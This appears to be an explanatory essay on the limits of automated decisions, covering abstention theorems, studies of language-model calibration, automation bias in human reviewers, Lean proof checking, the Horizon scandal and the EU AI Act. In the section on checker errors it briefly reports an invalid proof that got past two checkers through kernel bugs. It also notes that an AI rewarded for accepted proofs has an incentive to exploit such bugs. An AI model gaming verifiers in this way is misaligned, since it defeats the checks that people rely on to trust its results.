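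The fourth claim, about explanations, is that even an algorithm that is right about every permitted description may give an answer that nobody can prove correct from the standard axioms of mathematics. Suppose the rate programs search for a proof that, in their own case, it is best to give all the time to the first treatment, or a proof that it is best to give it all to the second. If they find one, they lower that treatment's rate, which makes the proof's conclusion false. If the axioms prove no such falsehoods, the search never succeeds and the rates stay equal. Both answers are then correct, but neither can be proved from the axioms.

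Bastounis and colleagues describe a system that runs the comparison for a number of minutes the user chooses, then gives either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". With enough time, it answers every problem whose rates differ. The time limit is necessary because a system that could determine by itself exactly when to give up could also detect equal rates. They also prove more generally that such a system can eventually answer a given set of cases, and abstain on all others, exactly when membership of the set is confirmable and some algorithm answers those cases correctly.

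When the rates are equal, this system outputs "I don't know" however long it runs, even though any split would be correct. By contrast, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests systems on questions about images and other evidence, counts abstention as correct when several answers are equally defensible. That makes sense for "Which answer is the right one?", but not for "Name a schedule that takes the least time".

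### Whether the paradox applies to people

A wrong choice between nearly equal rates does almost no harm. If the rates are 0.5 and 0.499999, the slower treatment takes 2.000004 seconds instead of 2. A system that only has to get the total time within a thousandth of a second of the minimum can always succeed by computing both rates precisely enough and choosing the one that appears larger. The theorem holds because Bastounis and colleagues measure the error in the schedule rather than in the total time, and "all first" differs greatly from "all second". That difference could matter if the treatments had different side effects, but then a doctor would not choose by time alone.

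Bastounis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a machine with human-like intelligence will also be fallible in human-like ways. They argue that an AI as intelligent as a person must pass the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. People give the same answer when somebody rewords a simple arithmetic problem, so the machine must too. For example, it must give the same answer to two wordings of the question of whether Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm.

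But these heights are plain numbers, which a program can compare exactly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It applies when a program describes the number, and people don't handle those cases consistently. Someone who received a dosage rate as thousands of lines of code would probably ask for the figure or say "I don't know", and a machine that imitated this person would do the same. Bastounis and colleagues write that saying "I don't know" is how human intelligence deals with the paradox. If so, a machine can pass the test without answering everything, and the theorem doesn't show that a machine that passes must make errors.

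The questions a system fails on can also be extremely long, because each contains the system's own program plus, in the language MATLAB, up to about 3,300 characters. A language model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, far more than it can accept as input. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs only the part of the program that handles arithmetic, but nobody has a general method for separating out that part of a neural network. They also argue that a human-like AI must accept questions of any length, since a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of 000…01 however many zeros it had. But the person only has to jump to the end, which is much easier than following a program of unlimited length.

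### Computably inseparable sets

The proof that a system which always answers must err is closely related to the older idea of computable inseparability. Two sets with no members in common are computably inseparable if no algorithm that always finishes can output "yes" for every member of one set and "no" for every member of the other. The output for cases in neither set doesn't matter.

One such pair consists of the programs that print "yes" when given their own text and the programs that print "no". If an algorithm S separated them, we could write a program q, as in the proof about halting, that runs S on whatever text it receives and prints the opposite of S's answer. Whichever answer S gave for q, it would put q in the wrong set, because q prints the opposite answer when given its own text.

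*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) applies this idea to the coverage of systems that can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", meaning the cases on which they give a definite answer. It considers a computably inseparable pair of sets, where the correct answer is "yes" for members of one and "no" for members of the other. If a system always finished, never erred and covered both sets, replacing every "I don't know" with "no" would turn it into an algorithm that separates them, which is impossible. A system that always finishes and never errs must therefore abstain on infinitely many members of the two sets. If it abstained on only finitely many, adding a list of their correct answers would make it cover both sets.

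Imamura's example uses a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a computer can list. Some statements are provable from these axioms, and others are refutable, meaning that their negations are provable. The sets of provable and refutable statements are computably inseparable, so any system that always finishes and never errs must abstain on some statements that have a proof or a refutation.

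This limit holds even though every one of those statements has a certificate, which a program could eventually find by going through all possible proofs in order. The same program would run forever on the statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. If its owners set a time limit so that it abstains on those, it will also abstain on some statements it would have settled with a longer search, because no computable formula gives a time limit long enough for all of them. Letting the system run forever removes the difficulty for this pair, but Imamura shows that it returns for harder pairs, whose members a program could confirm only if it also had a source of correct answers to the halting problem.

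Imamura claims no new theorem of computability theory and notes that the result does not estimate how often real systems err. The result is mainly useful for showing that a careful system must also abstain on some questions that have answers. It also implies that no error-free system has the greatest possible coverage. A programmer can always add a correct answer that such a system lacks, but can never add all the missing ones.

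Some kinds of question can all be answered correctly by an algorithm that never abstains. Presburger's algorithm does this for statements about adding whole numbers. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm for statements about adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers, such as "for every b and c, if b² is at least 4c, there is an x for which x² + bx + c = 0". Multiplication does not make this theory undecidable, as it does for whole numbers, because no condition written in these terms is true of exactly the whole numbers. Imamura adds that a language model won't necessarily answer these questions correctly just because such an algorithm exists.

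### Whether models recognise unanswerable questions

Researchers have also measured how well language models abstain. AbstentionBench, a common test, combines 20 collections of questions. Some questions leave out a necessary fact, rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. Each collection also contains answerable questions, so a model can't do well by always refusing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 of the test's questions, and always refusing would have been correct for only the 44.7% that were unanswerable.

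In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on questions from AbstentionBench and school mathematics problems with one necessary number removed. The 83 people whose answers they analysed recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, were all worse at abstaining than both the people and versions of the same models without the additional training in reasoning.

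The models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore changed the training reward to penalise reasoning after a model had determined whether anything was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and the chains of reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models could still answer the other questions.

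The comparison with people is not entirely fair. The people saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to refuse in their own words, though their instructions warned that information might be missing. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the training questions came from the same two tests as the questions used to measure the improvement. Still, the results show that training can change how often a model abstains when it should.

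A problem with a missing number resembles a lossy encoding because no reader can recover the number. But a reader can see that the problem lacks a number, whereas a record that gives a 6 and an 8 the same code shows no sign that information was lost. The computability theorems instead concern dosage problems that defeat a particular system but all have correct answers, which another program can find.

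Two papers draw a similar distinction for language models. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) separates questions that nobody could answer as they stand, such as "When did the war end?", from clear questions that a particular model will get wrong. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that existing tests classify each question the same way for every model, and instead examines why a particular model cannot answer it.

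### Whether models know when they are wrong

To decide whether to answer a clear question, a system needs a good estimate of its chance of being right. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) to answer questions from five collections and state their confidence in each answer. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

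The models often reported more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. An office using Chow's rule with an 80% threshold would have accepted all of those answers. Calibration was good on older, easier collections but poor on harder ones, such as SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts. For three of the four models, calibration error rose almost exactly in step with falling accuracy, as one would expect if they reported high confidence however hard the question was. The connection was weaker for Claude, which was the best calibrated overall.

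More reasoning improved calibration only when it also raised accuracy substantially. On graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose much more, because the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

Mei and colleagues also had a model check the reasoning behind an answer for flaws in a new session. One question was what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. In the first session, the model estimated the date from the artists' biographies and answered 1961, with 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969. In the second session, the model identified the date as a guess and lowered the confidence to 20%. Such reviews improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened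 it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These four models came out between December 2024 and February 2025, so the figures don't describe current models. The figures also have little to do with undecidability, because the tests were finite. The error-free system for dosage rates abstains until it has a proof, whereas these models report a number with no guarantee of accuracy. An office can check such numbers against the outcomes of past cases, but only if it finds out which of its decisions were wrong.

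## 1999 to 2026: people, proofs and courts as checks

An office can find out which of its program's decisions were wrong only if something other than the program, usually a person, checks them. The cost calculations for Chow's rule were based on the assumption that a caseworker gets every referred file right, and many laws that allow automated decisions only if a person reviews them depend on a similar assumption. Experiments don't support it, although unaided human judgement often does no better. When an answer comes with a proof, a second program can check it more reliably than people can. If nobody catches an error in time, a court may be the last check.

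### What oversight policies ask of people

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known of these is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are legal or similarly serious. Fourteen others stress that officials remain free to overrule the program. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

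Green found little evidence that reviewers can do what these policies expect of them. A ban on solely automated decisions may not apply if an official approves every output, even without reading it. Officials who use their own judgement often use it badly. London police who checked matches from a live facial-recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges have frequently overruled score-based recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates.

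The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed the first of these gaps. In December 2023 it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even when someone at the lender makes the final choice.

One case in Green's review went better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that a technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families, and that staff had overruled many of these scores. The staff had the details of the report and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. A reviewer who sees only the score, or only the record the program used, has nothing to compare it with and so cannot detect a fact that the encoding lost.

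### Experiments with wrong advice

Controlled experiments can measure how often people accept bad advice, because the researchers know which advice is bad. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

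| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. Weighted by that proportion, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced group did better than they would have done by accepting every suggestion unchecked, by about one percentage point.

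Explanations, a popular remedy, did little in a larger experiment. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without advice, the clinicians judged 73% of the possible causes correctly. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points. Advice from a model with a built-in bias, such as reporting pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11 points. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Their accuracy still fell by 9 points with the biased model, and the two-point difference from clinicians who saw no heat map could be due to chance.

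Training in using AI doesn't seem to be enough either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered critically evaluating a chatbot's answers. The half who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no deliberate errors. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the others.

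These experiments used unusually bad advice, so an ordinary system would do less harm than they found. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people without it, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combining the two tended to help when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to make the results worse when the AI alone was more accurate. A likely reason is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at recognising wrong advice.

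An office that adds a reviewer to a fairly accurate program may therefore make more errors. It might do better to give the reviewer a different task. Sweden's MASAI trial, which covered about 106,000 women, tested using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest risk scores. In the comparison group, two read every scan. Results published in 2025 showed that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The AI-supported group also had 44% fewer readings and about the same rate of false alarms. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from dividing the work differently.

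### Comparing human and algorithmic errors

People also make errors, and a person reading the same record as a program has the same accuracy ceiling, so the fact that a program must sometimes be wrong is not a reason to prefer a person. Choosing between them requires comparing their error rates on the same decisions. Psychologists have made such comparisons since the 1950s. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared expert judgement, mostly in medicine and psychology, with a formula or statistical table. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In most of the rest, the two did about equally well.

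Comparing people with algorithms is harder when a decision prevents anyone from checking whether it was right. If a New York judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have come back to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly got around this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who had similar cases. They estimated that an algorithm could have reduced failures such as missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 42% without more failures. These estimates come from simulations that assume the judges were trying to predict the same thing as the algorithm.

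A real trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a less favourable result. In about 1,900 cases, researchers randomised whether the judge saw a risk score based on nine facts about the defendant's age and record. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the scores did not noticeably improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. The New York study tested a more elaborate algorithm, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a result for one algorithm cannot be assumed to hold for another.

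Sometimes people and programs both predict poorly. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, gave online volunteers short descriptions of 1,000 defendants and asked whether each would be arrested again within two years. The majority view of each group of 20 volunteers was right for 67% of the defendants. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use, was right for 65%. A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS. One explanation is that the available facts contain little more information about what will happen, in which case a better reviewer would not help.

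### Answers that come with proofs

A mathematical proof is a certificate, so checking it need not depend on a reviewer's judgement. But people check written proofs slowly and can miss errors. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about stacking spheres. A team of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write out every step for a computer to check, which took about 20 person-years of work and 500,000 lines.

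AI has greatly reduced the effort of producing formal proofs. Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. Lean is a language for stating and proving theorems, and its kernel checks the proofs. Checking requires no mathematical insight, but it may require a large computer. The mathematician behind the blog Xena, whom Anthropic asked to look at the Fermat proof, ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

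The largest test of this kind of check began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

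These numbers alone are weak evidence for machine checking. Since 55% of the manuscripts had no code and a single mistake invalidated all three, there was about an even chance that the mistake would be in a manuscript without code, even if the checking did nothing. The better argument is that the kernel rejects invalid steps, however plausible they look. A plus where there should be a minus makes the next step invalid, so an attempt to put the faulty argument into Lean would have failed at that line.

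### What the kernel checked

A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's rules, but not that it is the statement people care about. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Fermat's theorem is about positive integers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

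This mistake could not mislead anyone for long, because a false statement has no proof for the kernel to accept. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. If the writer had required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, so the statement would be vacuously true and the kernel would accept a one-line proof. This gap between a formula and what a mathematician meant by it is a narrower form of Brian Cantwell Smith's gap between a specification and the world.

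A person can close this gap more easily when the statement is short. One of OpenAI's manuscripts proves a major result about where the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of prime numbers, can be zero. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so an expert can read it in minutes. By contrast, an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, from the company Axiom, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Xena covered the proof in November, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. The author's best evidence that the statement is right was that the system had proved it. This is reasonable evidence, because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem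 false, but it is less useful for ruling out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the code leaves out the main result. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI theorems that have Lean code. The paper on Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, proves the conjecture in full, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* described the release as including formal versions of "many of the proofs". But a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main result. The same caution applies to OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the kernel accepted one counterexample,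 which is enough to refute the conjecture, while the accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI translating a proof from English into Lean may change the argument until the kernel accepts it. The formal proof is then valid, but the English one may still contain a mistake. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's September proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is harder than the halting problem.

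This matters to someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its method. It doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because any valid formal proof of the right statement establishes it. The undecidability result is also a worst-case result about all possible texts. A mathematician who is unsure what a particular sentence means can ask, or settle on one reading and formalise that.

### Errors in the checker

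The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was invalid, but it exploited a bug in Lean and another in a slightly outdated version of Nanoda, a separately written checker, and both accepted it. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a clear report. He concludes that a second checker is still worthwhile, because the proof needed two unrelated bugs to pass both.

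Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was less impressed by independent checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura described several. After the Collatz incident, an AI system specialised in cybersecurity had helped to find more faults in Lean's kernel, and Nanoda caught all of them. Paulson could reply that these faults came from a deliberate search for bugs and that no genuine proof had depended on them. But the search also shows why a second checker is useful, since an AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted has a reason to find such faults and would have to get past both programs at once.

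By October Lean came with four additional checkers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them and proved that it never accepts a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is partly circular, and compiler bugs remain possible. The developers therefore also produced a version in another programming language. The remaining risk of accepting a false theorem seems small compared with the risk that somebody misreads a theorem.

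Few automated decisions about people can have certificates this strong, but a heating-grant program could attach a simple one that lists the facts it used and the rule it applied, such as "income €31,000, limit €30,000, refused". A second program can check that 31,000 is more than 30,000. It can't check the income, but the applicant can, and will notice if the real figure is €21,000. The list also makes it easier to spot a missing fact that is relevant, such as a medical condition. These checks depend on the applicant reading the letter and being able to appeal. Green objects that such rights leave it to people to act after a decision has already harmed them.

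### Computer evidence in English courts

A court usually has to judge a computer's output without any certificate. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from April 2000. Since then the courts have applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

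The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended the repeal because it considered the old test burdensome and not much use. It cited the legal scholar Colin Tapper's view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by entering the wrong data. The presumption depends heavily on this view, because if errors are easy to see, a defendant harmed by one can point to it. The errors in the Xerox scans, the compressed photographs and the Post Office's accounting system were not easy to see.

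The Post Office began installing this system, Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, had to make up any difference between Horizon's figures and the cash they held. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases involving Horizon evidence. Some went to prison, including Seema Misra, who was pregnant when a judge sentenced her in 2010.

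Horizon's faults were bugs that programmers could correct once they had found the cause, and no theorem made them unavoidable. In 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, transferred £8,000 to another branch. The screen appeared to freeze, the subpostmaster pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts then showed a difference of £24,000, though that cash had never existed.

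A subpostmaster could see that the accounts showed a shortfall, but not why. Fujitsu had the error logs that might have explained it, and its staff could also change branch accounts remotely. The presumption required defendants to produce evidence of a fault, but their opponents held that evidence. Tapper's distinction fails here because an error's effect can be obvious while its cause is hidden. A shortfall caused by a bug that adds a transaction looks the same in the accounts as one caused by a dishonest clerk.

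A low overall error rate would not have made the convictions safe either. Suppose that one of every 10,000 monthly accounts shows a false shortfall because of a bug, and another shows a real one because somebody stole money. The system is then right about 99.99% of accounts, but half of the shortfalls it reports are false. Prosecutors who describe a system as reliable usually mean the 99.99%, but the relevant figure is the 50%, because a court sees only accounts with shortfalls.

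In December 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, which was still the law when the consultation closed that April.

Bringing back section 69 would probably not be enough, because the old test relied on the doubtful assumption that someone who used a computer every day would know if it was faulty. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working properly. Post Office branches used an earlier accounting program, Capture, in the 1990s, while section 69 was in force. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*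 (2026) reports that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that convictions involving Capture are unsafe.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Peter Ladkin, proposed in 2021 that any party relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults and how its owners manage them. If that raised doubts, that party would have to prove that none of the faults could have affected the evidence. This seems the better approach because it puts the burden on the party that can examine the system. It would have helped the subpostmasters, since Fujitsu had recorded many of the bugs, but it would do less for someone harmed by a fault nobody had found, such as the one Xerox shipped for eight years.

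### The European duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule or stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

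These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, policing and public benefits, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus amendment moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

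Article 14 is more realistic than the policies in Green's survey that only require a person to be present. But people who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it, and the doctors in Pakistan had been taught to evaluate a chatbot's answers. The Act also relies on malfunctions producing something an attentive person could notice. An overseer could notice a system that suddenly refuses every applicant, but not one that refuses a few households because the form had no box for their circumstances, unless the overseer can speak to the applicants or see their original papers. An agency could test its overseers before the duty applies by mixing files with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch.

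The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A hand-coded heating-grant program could therefore be exempt from the duty of oversight even if it loses the same facts as a neural network.

When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical feature, the Act generally bars anyone from acting on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the two may make the same mistakes, as separately written programs can, because they look at the same two photographs. A stranger who resembles the suspect closely enough to fool one may well fool the other.
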